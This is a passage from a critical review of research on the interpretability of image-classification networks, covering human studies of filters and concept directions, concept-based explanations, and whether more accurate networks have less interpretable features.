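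The study covered 80 filters from 43 layers. For each filter, Colin and colleagues took the 300 images that activated it most and used CRAFT's matrix factorisation to describe the activations on those images with ten directions. They kept the direction that was most often the strongest. Each participant completed 40 trials, either all with filters or all with directions. Of 560 people, 393 passed the practice and attention checks, giving 15,720 answers across three experiments.

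People chose correctly more often with directions than with filters in all three experiments, and each difference was statistically significant. The advantage grew with depth, which would make sense if later layers have more polysemantic filters, as researchers found in InceptionV1.

Participants could sometimes choose correctly without noticing the feature a filter responds to. If a deep filter responds to fish scales, its right panel may contain only fish and its left panel only dogs, so anyone can pick the fish without noticing the scales. The second experiment used a control based on WordNet, a hierarchy of word meanings, to limit this shortcut. People who saw filters from the last part of the network then did much worse than in the first experiment. Over all layers, though, the gap between filters and directions did not differ significantly between the two experiments. Colin and colleagues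 concede that the control only partly worked.

The choice of directions also matters. In *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, the revised version of the paper, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) defend taking the most frequent of the ten. A random choice might pick up noise, and choosing by importance to the prediction would favour directions over filters. That is reasonable, but the experiment still compares everything a filter responds to with only the most common pattern among its top images. A direction for cats' heads may be clear, but a reader needs another direction to learn that the filter also responds to bumpers. Using directions therefore makes each feature easier to recognise but gives the reader more features to interpret.

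Colin and colleagues call the task a loose proxy for interpretability, because people can group images correctly without being able to explain what the images have in common.

### Whether the network relies on the clearer features

A feature could be clear to people and unimportant to the network. To check this, Colin and colleagues set a feature to zero on the 300 images that activated it most, ran the rest of the network and recorded how far the class score fell. In 2024 they reported that removing a direction generally lowered the score significantly more than removing a filter, and that the gap widened with depth. In the revised version, they added a second network, VGG16, and claimed only that directions are "at least as decision-relevant" as filters. They found no significant difference in ResNet50 and a slight advantage for directions in VGG16.

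The weaker claim is also easier to defend, because removing a direction can change many filters at once. Suppose four filters each have an activation of 1, and a class gives each a weight of 1, for a score of 4. Removing one filter lowers the score to 3, while removing a direction spread equally over all four lowers it to 0. The direction has a larger effect because removing it changes more filters, regardless of what it represents.

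Still, these results give no sign that features must matter less to the network to be clearer to people. Doumanoglou and colleagues suggested such a conflict in 2025, on weak evidence. Neither team's measure shows how well a network would classify using only the clear directions, because both measures change one feature at a time.

### Reading a list of concepts

An explanation usually contains several concepts, which the reader has to find in the photograph and combine. *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2023) tested how well people do this with a network that classifies scenes. The explanations give each concept a weight for each class, and the class score is the sum of the weights of the concepts present.

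They recruited 125 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk and showed each of them ten images. Three groups received lists of 8, 16 or 32 concepts and marked the ones they could see. The interface turned these marks into scores for four possible scenes, and participants chose the scene they thought the network had predicted. A fourth group received ten example images for a predicted scene instead of concepts.

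| Explanation | Concepts in the image that people recognised (%) | Median time per image (seconds) | Correct predictions of the network's answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7 | 17.4 | 64.8 |
| 16 concepts | 61.0 | 27.5 | 63.2 |
| 32 concepts | 56.8 | 46.2 | 63.6 |
| Example images | not applicable | 11.6 | 60.0 |

For the concept groups, the last column shows how often the scene that scored highest on participants' marks matched the network's answer. Ramaswamy and colleagues used only photographs for which correct marks lead to that answer, so perfect marking would have scored 100%. The shortfall of about 35 points therefore comes from mistakes in recognising concepts.

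For example, the explanation might give "bedroom" 2.0 points for a bed and 0.5 for a lamp, and "living room" 1.0 for a lamp and 0.8 for a cushion. A photograph with all three objects scores 2.5 for bedroom and 1.8 for living room. Someone who overlooks the bed gets only 0.5 for bedroom and wrongly chooses living room. Even an explanation that matches the network on every test image can mislead people about a third of the time.

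The concept lists were at most five points better than the example images, which took less time. With about 30 people per group and standard deviations of 22 to 30 points, a gap of that size could easily be due to chance.

### Where the limit of 32 concepts comes from

Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using no more than 32 concepts, mainly because of participants' stated preferences. In another part of the study, participants saw bar charts showing how often explanations with 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 concepts matched the network's prediction, then chose the explanation they preferred. The most popular choice was 16 concepts (33% of participants), followed by 8 (28%) and 32 (21%). Only 6% chose 64.

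The performance results don't support a limit of 32 concepts. Recognition fell by more between 8 and 16 concepts than between 16 and 32, and accuracy in predicting the network's answer barely changed. The recognition task also had no version with 64 concepts. Judged by recognition alone, the limit might well be lower than 32.

Recognition could have fallen partly because people rushed. They spent about 2.2 seconds per concept with 8 concepts and 1.4 seconds with 32, including the time they needed to choose a scene. The longer lists also contained concepts that weren't in the shorter ones, and these may have been harder to spot. The recognition figure also excludes concepts that people marked by mistake, so someone who marked the whole list would score 100%.

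ICE needed 30 or more concepts per class to keep its loss of accuracy to 2–5%, but nearly three quarters of the participants in the study by Ramaswamy and colleagues preferred 16 concepts or fewer. That limit applies to concepts that someone has to check, so a bottleneck can have hundreds of concepts and still show a reader only the few that contribute most to one decision, as De Santis and colleagues intended. Ramaswamy and colleagues note that their participants knew little about machine learning, and that developers looking for faults might accept longer lists if the explanations were more correct.

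### Concepts that are harder to detect than the class

An explanation such as "bathroom, because of the toilet and the shower" suggests that the network first detects those objects and then infers the room. Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that this is doubtful if the objects are harder to detect than the room.

They trained linear classifiers to detect concepts from the features of a ResNet18 and compared them with classifiers for the classes. They measured average precision and, because common things tend to score higher on it, adjusted it as if concepts and classes were equally common. The median was 7.6% for the concepts in Broden and 37.5% for 365 kinds of scene. For birds, it was 2.3% for the concepts and 65.9% for the species.

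The same pattern appeared within individual explanations from Interpretable Basis Decomposition, a method that writes a class score as a weighted sum of concepts plus a remainder. "Bathroom" scored 43.3%, while its five main concepts ranged from 39.9% for "toilet" to 9.6% for "screen door". All ten scenes examined had at least one main concept that was harder to detect than the scene itself. Some other concepts were easier to detect than their scenes, such as "cow", which scored 63.7% against 19.2% for "pasture".

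Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that an explanation can be correct only if its concepts are easy to learn. This is too strong, because several unreliable clues can combine to give a reliable answer. If five detectors are each right 70% of the time and err independently, a majority vote among them is right about 84% of the time, so a class that depends on all five can be easier to recognise than any one of its concepts. The comparison between classes and concepts also favours the classes if the network learned them by adjusting all its layers, since the concepts were learned only by a linear classifier on features that were already fixed.

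The finding is still a good reason to be suspicious. With 112 bird concepts, the post-hoc bottleneck of Yuksekgonul and colleagues came within 2.4 points of the original classifier's accuracy. If many such concepts are nearly undetectable, that accuracy could come from combining weak but real evidence, or from scores that help identify the species without measuring the named concept. A user who reads "grey wing" in the explanation can't tell which of these is happening.

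### The same network explained with different photographs

Concept labels have to come from a set of labelled photographs, called the probe dataset. Ramaswamy and colleagues explained the same scene classifier with two different probe datasets, both parts of Broden, which were ADE20k (19,733 images) and Pascal (10,103 images).

Ramaswamy and colleagues used the method of Bau and colleagues to label 123 filters with two datasets, ADE20k and Pascal. For 60 of the filters, the two datasets gave very different labels. Filter 239 was a "pool table" detector according to ADE20k, with an IoU of 0.069, and a "horse" detector according to Pascal, with an IoU of 0.171, both above the 0.04 cut-off. They report that a filter's score for the other dataset's label was usually below the cut-off, which suggests that most of these filters were not responding to both things.

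Explanations of whole classes changed as well. The main concepts for "corn field" were field, plant, sky and streetlight with ADE20k, but tire, sky, dog, water and signboard with Pascal. One likely reason is that the datasets contain different things. For example, dogs appear in 12% of Pascal images but only 0.5% of ADE20k images.

The concept directions also differed between the two datasets. For 32 concepts that appear in both, Ramaswamy and colleagues learned one direction from each dataset and measured the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The cosine averaged about 0.08, an angle of roughly 85 degrees. Both directions detected their concept fairly well, yet they were not much closer to each other than two random directions in a space of several hundred dimensions.

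This doesn't necessarily mean that the network represents a dog differently in the two datasets. The weights that best detect a concept also depend on what else is in the photographs, as in the earlier example of "car" and "red". Learning each direction separately on two halves of the same dataset would show how much directions vary even when the dataset stays the same. Either way, the explanation a reader gets may change with the choice of dataset, even though the network is the same. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using a probe dataset similar to the training images.

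### Understandability by definition

The same team turned the choice between faithful and understandable explanations into settings that a user can adjust. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *UFO*, explain a network in two linear steps. One turns the network's features into concept scores, and the other turns a limited number of those scores into class scores. Training minimises

Loss = λ₁ × imitation error + λ₂ × concept error

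The imitation error measures how far the explanation is from the network's output. The concept error measures how far the concept scores are from people's labels. λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between these two errors.

Users set faithfulness by choosing whether the explanation should imitate all the network's class scores or only its winning class. Understandability depends on how complex the two steps are, how many concepts they use and what form the concept scores take. Yes-or-no scores count as the most understandable, followed by probabilities and then unrestricted numbers. The experiments vary only the form of the concept scores. They allow 16 concepts for telling indoor from outdoor scenes and 32 for the other tasks.

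The table gives the average distance between the explanation's outputs and the network's outputs when the explanation imitates all the class scores. A smaller distance means a more faithful explanation.

| Form of the concept scores | Indoor or outdoor | 16 groups of scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted number | 0.93 | 1.26 |
| Probability | 6.79 | 2.54 |
| Yes or no | 4.20 | 2.95 |

For individual scenes, the distance was 2.20 with unrestricted numbers and 4.12 with yes or no. Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that making an explanation more understandable makes it less faithful. Unrestricted numbers were the most faithful in these tests, but the order is not consistent. On indoor and outdoor scenes, probabilities did worse than yes or no. When the explanation was trained to imitate only the winning class on that task, unrestricted numbers also did worse than yes or no, at 15.08 against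 7.13. That result is weaker evidence, though, because nothing in that training makes the explanation match the network's other scores.

A more serious problem is that the yes-or-no version differs from the others in both form and source. Its concepts are yes-or-no labels given by people, while the other versions use continuous scores computed from the network's features. Suppose the network recognises bedrooms partly by the texture of blankets. A computed "bed" score can be a little higher when that texture is present, and so include information about the texture as if it were about beds, which a human label can't do. Ramaswamy and colleagues accept that the continuous scores may include information about other concepts. Some of the faithfulness these scores gain may therefore come from the leakage that makes concept bottlenecks hard to trust. Rounding the computed scores to yes or no would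 separate the effect of the form from the effect of the source.

Nobody tested these explanations on people, and some of them look odd. When the yes-or-no version imitated only the winning class, the concepts with the largest positive or negative weights for "bedroom" were "cap", "buffet" and "saucepan". When it imitated all the class scores, they were "bed", "building" and "pillow", with "building" counting against "bedroom". Both explanations are in the most understandable category, but most readers would surely find the second more helpful. The experiment shows a trade-off between faithfulness and the form of the concept scores, and that form may or may not affect what people understand.

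### Clarity and trust

Panousis and Marcos (2026), in *Clarity*, propose a score for concept bottlenecks and compare it with people's judgements. It combines three quantities between 0 and 1. Accuracy is the share of images the bottleneck classifies correctly. Sparsity is the share of concepts that are inactive for an image, and precision is the share of active concepts that are really present according to human labels. Clarity is their harmonic mean:

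Clarity = 3 / (1/accuracy + 1/sparsity + 1/precision)

A harmonic mean is low if any one of the three values is low. The table shows two of the bottlenecks that Panousis and Marcos trained on 200 bird species with 312 labelled attributes.

| Source of the concept scores | Accuracy | Sparsity | Precision | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictor trained on attribute labels | 0.696 | 0.962 | 0.527 | 0.69 |
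| CLIP, without attribute labels | 0.766 | 0.838 | 0.148 | 0.32 |

The first bottleneck uses about 12 attributes per image, roughly half of which are present. The second is more accurate but uses about 51, most of which are absent. Two of Panousis and Marcos's example birds have 28 and 30 of the 312 attributes, so choosing attributes at random would give a precision of 0.09 to 0.10 for these birds. The post-hoc bottleneck of Yuksekgonul and colleagues had a precision of only 0.109 with the same attributes, although they designed it for other sets of concepts.

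Panousis and Marcos describe a trade-off in which bottlenecks gain accuracy by using concepts wrongly. Their results suggest that training with attribute labels can sometimes avoid this trade-off, though someone has to label the attributes. On birds, with a larger CLIP model and the same method of selecting concepts, the bottleneck trained with labels had an accuracy of 77.5% and a precision of 0.538, compared with 76.4% and 0.182 without them. On scenes, the labels raised precision from 0.131 to 0.345, but accuracy fell from 62.0% to 56.4%. All these bottlenecks use features from vision transformers, so the results are only indirect evidence about convolutional networks.

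In the human study, 50 people each judged 30 images. For each image, they saw the active concepts, with numbers and colours showing how much each one supported or opposed the bottleneck's answer. Using only this information, they rated how likely the answer was to be right, from −2 (almost surely wrong) to 2 (almost surely right). Panousis and Marcos call a model's average rating its trust score.

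Trust had a correlation of 0.97 with Clarity, 0.94 with precision and 0.63 with sparsity. The reported correlations and *p*-values imply that the comparison included only eight models, far too few to establish that Clarity predicts trust better than precision does. Leaving sparsity out of the Clarity formula gave the same correlation with trust. The safest conclusion is that people trust a model more when the concepts it lists are in the picture.

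The correlation between trust and accuracy was −0.47, so people tended to trust the less accurate models more, though with only eight models this could be chance. Panousis and Marcos write that people can't reliably judge whether a model is correct when its Clarity is low, but an average rating can't establish that. Suppose a model is right on 70 of 100 images. Someone who rates every answer 1 gives it a trust score of 1 without distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. Someone who rates every right answer 1 and every wrong one −1 judges perfectly, but the trust score is only 0.4. Comparing the ratings for right answers with those for wrong ones would measure whether the concepts help people notice mistakes.

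## Comparing accuracy and interpretability across trained networks

If making features more interpretable reduces accuracy, the most accurate networks should tend to have the least interpretable features. Researchers can check this by measuring existing networks. Those who have done so disagree, largely because they measure interpretability in different ways.

### More object detectors, usually more accuracy

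Bau and colleagues counted unique detectors in the last convolutional layer of four network architectures. The count rose from AlexNet to GoogLeNet to VGG to ResNet, which is also roughly the order of their accuracy on ImageNet. Networks trained to recognise scenes had more detectors than networks trained on ImageNet's objects, perhaps because a scene contains several objects that a network can use to recognise it.

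On the new task that Bau and colleagues used, recognising 40 human actions, accuracy tended to be higher for networks with more object detectors.

However, the networks fell into two clusters. Those trained on labelled images generally had more object detectors and higher accuracy than the self-supervised ones, which had learned without labels through tasks such as solving jigsaws or colouring grey photographs. The self-supervised networks were also all based on AlexNet, while the labelled group included deeper designs. Differences in training and architecture could therefore account for much of the correlation.

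The best features for recognising actions came from a ResNet-152 trained on ImageNet, although the same architecture trained on the scene dataset Places365 had more object detectors. Bau and colleagues suggest that the concepts a network detects also have to suit the task. A bed detector may help to recognise a bedroom but is little use for telling whether someone is playing a guitar or a violin.

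Width may explain part of the ranking, since ResNet-152's last convolutional layer has 2,048 filters and AlexNet's has 256. However, extra width alone soon stopped helping AlexNet.

### Nine networks judged by people

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, tested interpretability with people instead of a list of concepts. People had to pick which of two photographs activates a unit more strongly, much the same task that Colin and colleagues used later. The example images they saw were either photographs or feature visualisations, which are synthetic images optimised to activate the unit.

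The study covered seven convolutional networks and two vision transformers, ranging in size from GoogLeNet (6.8 million parameters) to ConvNeXt-B (89 million). The researchers randomly selected 84 units from each network and showed each unit to 30 people. They collected more than 130,000 responses, of which 76,000 passed their quality checks.

With photographs as examples, people were right about 80% of the time for every network. The networks' accuracy on ImageNet ranged from about 60% to 85%, but people's scores showed no dependence on it. People scored slightly lower with ConvNeXt and the transformer than with GoogLeNet, and most differences between networks were not statistically significant.

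Zimmermann and colleagues chose the number of units so that they could detect a difference of ten percentage points between two networks, which they considered the smallest difference of practical importance. The study is good evidence against a large effect of accuracy on interpretability, but it could have missed an effect of a few points.

Human scores with feature visualisations fell as network accuracy rose. This trend is based on only seven networks, because the researchers had no method they trusted for generating such images for transformers. One of the seven, a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial images, scored higher than every other network except GoogLeNet. Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on ordinary images, so this network may explain part of the trend. The abstract describes modern networks as "sacrificing interpretability for accuracy", which is too strong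 given the results with photographs.

The 80% figure also overstates how clear the units are, because the two photographs in each question came from the extremes of the unit's activations. When the researchers chose less extreme photographs for two of the networks, starting at the 99th percentile of activation, people's performance dropped sharply. With feature visualisations, it fell almost to chance. The units people understood well in the easier version were not reliably the ones they understood in the harder version. A ranking of networks based on extreme activations may therefore be a poor guide to how well people understand a unit's response to an ordinary photograph.

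### An automated score for 835 networks

Testing every unit of even one network with human participants would be expensive. In *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024) replaced the participants with DreamSim, a model that rates how similar two images look to people. Their Machine Interpretability Score estimates how easily a person could answer the same two-choice question.

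For each of the two new photographs, the method calculates its average similarity to the strongly activating examples and subtracts its average similarity to the weakly activating ones. Suppose the correct photograph has similarities of 0.60 and 0.30, a difference of 0.30. The other has 0.35 and 0.45, a difference of −0.10. The gap between the two differences is 0.40. A constant then adjusts the scale, and a sigmoid function turns the result into a probability:

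*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.40/0.16)) = 0.92

The unit's score is the average of *p* over 20 such questions. The published formula multiplies by 0.16 instead of dividing by it, but then no score could exceed 0.66, since similarities lie between −1 and 1, and many units score far higher.

The score agrees well with the 2023 human results, with a correlation of 0.98 for network averages and 0.80 for individual units, close to the maximum of about 0.82 that noise in the human answers allows. The researchers also used the score to pick out the clearest and least clear untested units in GoogLeNet and a ResNet-50. The 236 new participants did best on the high-scoring units and worst on the low-scoring ones.

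Zimmermann and colleagues then scored more than 70 million units in 835 networks for interpretability. The network averages ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91, with GoogLeNet the highest. More accurate networks tended to score lower, with a correlation of −0.54 in the paper's plot and −0.50 in its text. Even the stronger correlation leaves about 70% of the variation between networks unexplained.

This is consistent with the 2023 human study. The networks' averages span only about 11 points, so most pairs differ by less than the ten points that study could reliably detect.

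The networks differed mainly in their worst units. The clearest units scored around 0.95 in nearly every network, but some networks had a large group scoring just above 0.5, the score expected from guessing. A network with a lower average score can still have many more clear units if it is larger. GoogLeNet has about 7,000 units, while the 835 networks have about 84,000 on average.

This may partly explain why Bau and colleagues found the opposite pattern. Suppose one layer has 256 filters, 100 of which (39%) detect different concepts, and another has 2,048 filters, 300 of which (15%) do. The wider layer has more unique detectors, but a smaller share of its filters are clear. Someone looking for as many recognisable concepts as possible would prefer the wider layer, but someone who has to make sense of every filter would prefer the narrower one.

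Other design differences matter. Bau and colleagues looked only at the last convolutional layer, while the automated score covers nearly all layers. Units in normalisation layers scored lower than units in convolutional layers, so a network's average depends partly on how many layers of each type it has. Both measures test single units, so they miss concepts represented by combinations of units.

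### Clear features early in training

Zimmermann and colleagues also followed one ResNet-50 through 100 epochs (passes through the training images), which kept the architecture and data constant. The average interpretability score rose to about 0.93 in the first epoch, then declined for the rest of training while accuracy improved.

The researchers suggest that the network first learns simple features such as colours, which are easy to recognise but only weakly related to the classes. Blue, for example, makes a fish slightly more likely. Later, they think, the network replaces these with more complex features that classify better but are harder to interpret. The units whose scores fell most look consistent with this, though they did not test it directly.

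Counting object detectors would probably have given a different result. In the scene-trained AlexNet of Bau and colleagues, detectors for objects and parts only began to appear after about 10,000 training steps of 256 images each, or roughly one pass through the network's 2.4 million training images. The ResNet-50's automated score peaked at about the same stage, when the network might still have had few object detectors. People can find a blue detector and a wheel detector equally clear, but colours would explain much less about why an image shows a bicycle.

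### Measuring interpretability by the accuracy that survives

Shen, Qi and colleagues (2025) report in *Enhancing Pre-trained Representation Classifiability Can Boost Its Interpretability* that more accurate networks are more interpretable. Their Inherent Interpretability Score measures how much accuracy remains when a classifier can use only concept scores.

The calculation starts with a library of concepts, each represented by a direction in the network's feature space. Three of the four libraries use image patches. A concept in these libraries can be a randomly chosen patch, a cluster of similar patches, or a group of patches that training puts together to maximise classification accuracy. The fourth library uses words and phrases from the language model GPT-3, with directions fitted to match CLIP's scores for them.

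Multiplying the features by these directions gives one score per concept. The method then sets the weakest scores to zero. If *s* is the share to remove, the cut-off *t* is the largest absolute value among the removed scores, and each score *c* becomes

*c* × max(|*c*| − *t*, 0)

With concept scores of 5, −3, 2 and 1 and *s* = 0.5, the cut-off is 2. The scores become 5 × 3 = 15, −3 × 1 = −3, 0 and 0.

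Shen and colleagues train a linear classifier on these reduced scores and divide its accuracy by that of a linear classifier trained on the original features. They repeat this for several values of *s* and plot the ratio against *s*. The Inherent Interpretability Score is the estimated area under this curve. If the ratio fell linearly from 100% at *s* = 0 to 80% at *s* = 1, the score would be 0.90.

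They applied it to 14 networks: five ResNets, four ConvNeXts and five transformers. On ImageNet, birds and two sets of small photographs, scores generally rose with accuracy. This pattern was more consistent within network families than across them. The size of the increase also varied a lot. From ResNet-18 to ResNet-152, the score rose from 0.949 to 0.976 on human actions but only from 0.912 to 0.915 on skin lesions.

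When a ResNet-50 was trained on ImageNet, the score was high at the start because the features and the concepts both gave very low accuracy. Later it gradually rose as accuracy improved. The Machine Interpretability Score fell over the same part of training for the same architecture and dataset. The training procedures may have differed, but the two scores more likely disagree because they measure different things.

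### Does this score have to rise with accuracy?

Arithmetic alone does not make the score rise with a network's accuracy. If one network is 60% accurate and another 80%, and their concepts support 54% accuracy in both cases, the first retains 90% of its accuracy and the second only 67.5%. The more accurate network needs better concept-based predictions to get the same score.

But the score can rise without any change in how understandable the features are. Suppose a network tells two equally common classes apart with one number, which follows a bell curve around −1 for one class and +1 for the other. The standard deviation is 1 in a weaker network, which gives 84.1% accuracy, and 0.5 in a stronger one, which gives 97.7%. Suppose also that switching to concepts increases each standard deviation by a quarter. The weaker network falls to 78.8% and retains 94% of its accuracy, while the stronger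 falls to 94.5% and retains 97%. The stronger network gets the higher score because its classes overlapped less before the switch.

A test by Shen and colleagues suggests that something like this happens in practice. Besides removing the weakest concepts first, they tried removing the strongest first, which left each explanation with only the concepts least related to the image. The table gives both results for birds.

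| Network | Accuracy (%) | Score, keeping the strongest concepts | Score, keeping the weakest concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 63.39 | 0.695 | 0.284 |
| ResNet-34 | 64.22 | 0.719 | 0.298 |
| ResNet-50 | 67.01 | 0.766 | 0.340 |
| ResNet-101 | 67.13 | 0.776 | 0.352 |
| ResNet-152 | 68.00 | 0.780 | 0.354 |

The scores in the last column are much lower, but they still rise with accuracy. Shen and colleagues take this as evidence that the correlation doesn't depend on how they remove concepts. It is also evidence that the correlation doesn't depend on a sensible explanation, since nobody would explain an image with the concepts that fit it least. The correlation also appears with the library of randomly chosen patches, many of which may show nothing a person would call a concept.

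The way the score averages over *s* adds to the problem. The word library for ImageNet has 4,751 concepts, so *s* has to be above 0.993 to leave at most 32, the limit that Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend. Values that high make up less than 1% of the range, so nearly all of the score comes from explanations far too long to read. The work on concept bottlenecks showed that enough random words can preserve a network's accuracy. Shen and colleagues do not report a comparison with random directions, which would show how much of the correlation depends on concepts.

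The score is better read as a measure of how well a network's class information survives a particular kind of compression. This is useful for building a concept bottleneck, because a more accurate network may well give a more accurate bottleneck. A higher score doesn't establish that people would find the network's features easier to understand.

### Fine-tuning a network to raise the score

Shen and colleagues went beyond correlation by training networks to score higher. They added a second classifier that reads 200 learned combinations of the features, with the weakest 10% set to zero. They then trained each network to minimise the combined classification error of both classifiers.

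| Network | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 75.66 | 77.36 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 82.42 | 82.63 |
| Swin-T | 81.46 | 81.80 |
| ViT-B | 80.58 | 81.07 |

All four networks improved, and Shen and colleagues conclude that interpretability and accuracy promote each other. But the networks also had up to 200 more epochs of training, with techniques such as label smoothing and cutmix, which often improve accuracy by themselves. The results don't include the obvious control, which is the same extra training without the second classifier. ResNet-50 gained the most, possibly because its original training was the simplest.

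The second classifier doesn't require anything interpretable either. Its 200 combinations have no names, and nothing in the training pushes them towards properties that people recognise. Setting more of them to zero should make an explanation shorter, but it didn't help accuracy much. After 100 epochs, a ResNet-50 reached 76.62% with none set to zero, 77.07% with 10% and 76.67% with 90%. Most of the gain over the original 75.66% therefore appeared without any sparsity.

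The full Inherent Interpretability Score, calculated with actual concepts, hardly changed. In ResNet-50 it rose from 0.9533 to 0.9573 in the first 40 epochs and to 0.9583 by epoch 200, although more than half of the accuracy gain came after epoch 40. The experiment shows that a network can gain accuracy while its score rises slightly, but not that the higher score caused the gain.

### Differences between networks and the cost of explaining one

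More recent comparisons are just as mixed. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) uses automated measures of how clear a unit's example images are and how many concepts they seem to show, and checks these measures against people's judgements. Transformers usually scored lower, but among convolutional networks, the larger and more accurate ones tended to have clearer units, contrary to the overall trend across the 835 networks.

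Accuracy and interpretability can rise together within each generation of networks but be negatively correlated across generations. Suppose two older networks have accuracies of 70% and 75% and interpretability scores of 0.88 and 0.89, while two newer ones have accuracies of 82% and 85% and scores of 0.83 and 0.84. Within each generation, the more accurate network is more interpretable, but across all four networks the correlation is −0.85. A change of architecture between generations could produce this negative correlation even if higher accuracy did not itself reduce interpretability.

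*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) compares six vision models, including general-purpose ones trained on very large collections of images. The rank correlations between ImageNet accuracy and three measures of interpretability were −0.48, −0.48 and −0.60, none of them statistically significant. The authors conclude that the two properties are largely independent. But with only six models, a rank correlation must reach about ±0.89 to be significant at the 5% level, so the study could easily have missed a real relationship. Its strongest correlation is almost the same as the −0.59 plotted for the 835 networks. More tellingly, two of the models, DINOv2 and SigLIP, matched CLIP's accuracy but scored about eight points lower on one of the interpretability measures, so networks can evidently differ in interpretability without differing in accuracy.

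In most of these comparisons, architecture, training data and training method vary together. Shen and colleagues, for instance, treat ViT-B and ViT-L as the same architecture with different numbers of parameters. But ViT-L also had different pre-training and took images of 512 by 512 pixels instead of 224 by 224, so its higher accuracy and score could come from any of these differences. A few of the pairs that Zimmermann and colleagues tested in 2023, such as a standard and an adversarially trained ResNet-50, isolate one factor more closely, but there are too few of them to separate all the possible causes.

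Even a perfectly controlled correlation across networks can't show how much accuracy a particular trained network would lose if it were rebuilt from concepts. Suppose that a 76% accurate network has clearer filters than an 85% accurate one. Choosing the clearer network would mean giving up nine percentage points of accuracy. Explaining the more accurate one after training would leave it at 85%, while a version rebuilt from concepts might reach 83% or 60%. To find out which, researchers have to rebuild that network's features and measure its accuracy again, as Zhang, Madumal and colleagues did with ICE.
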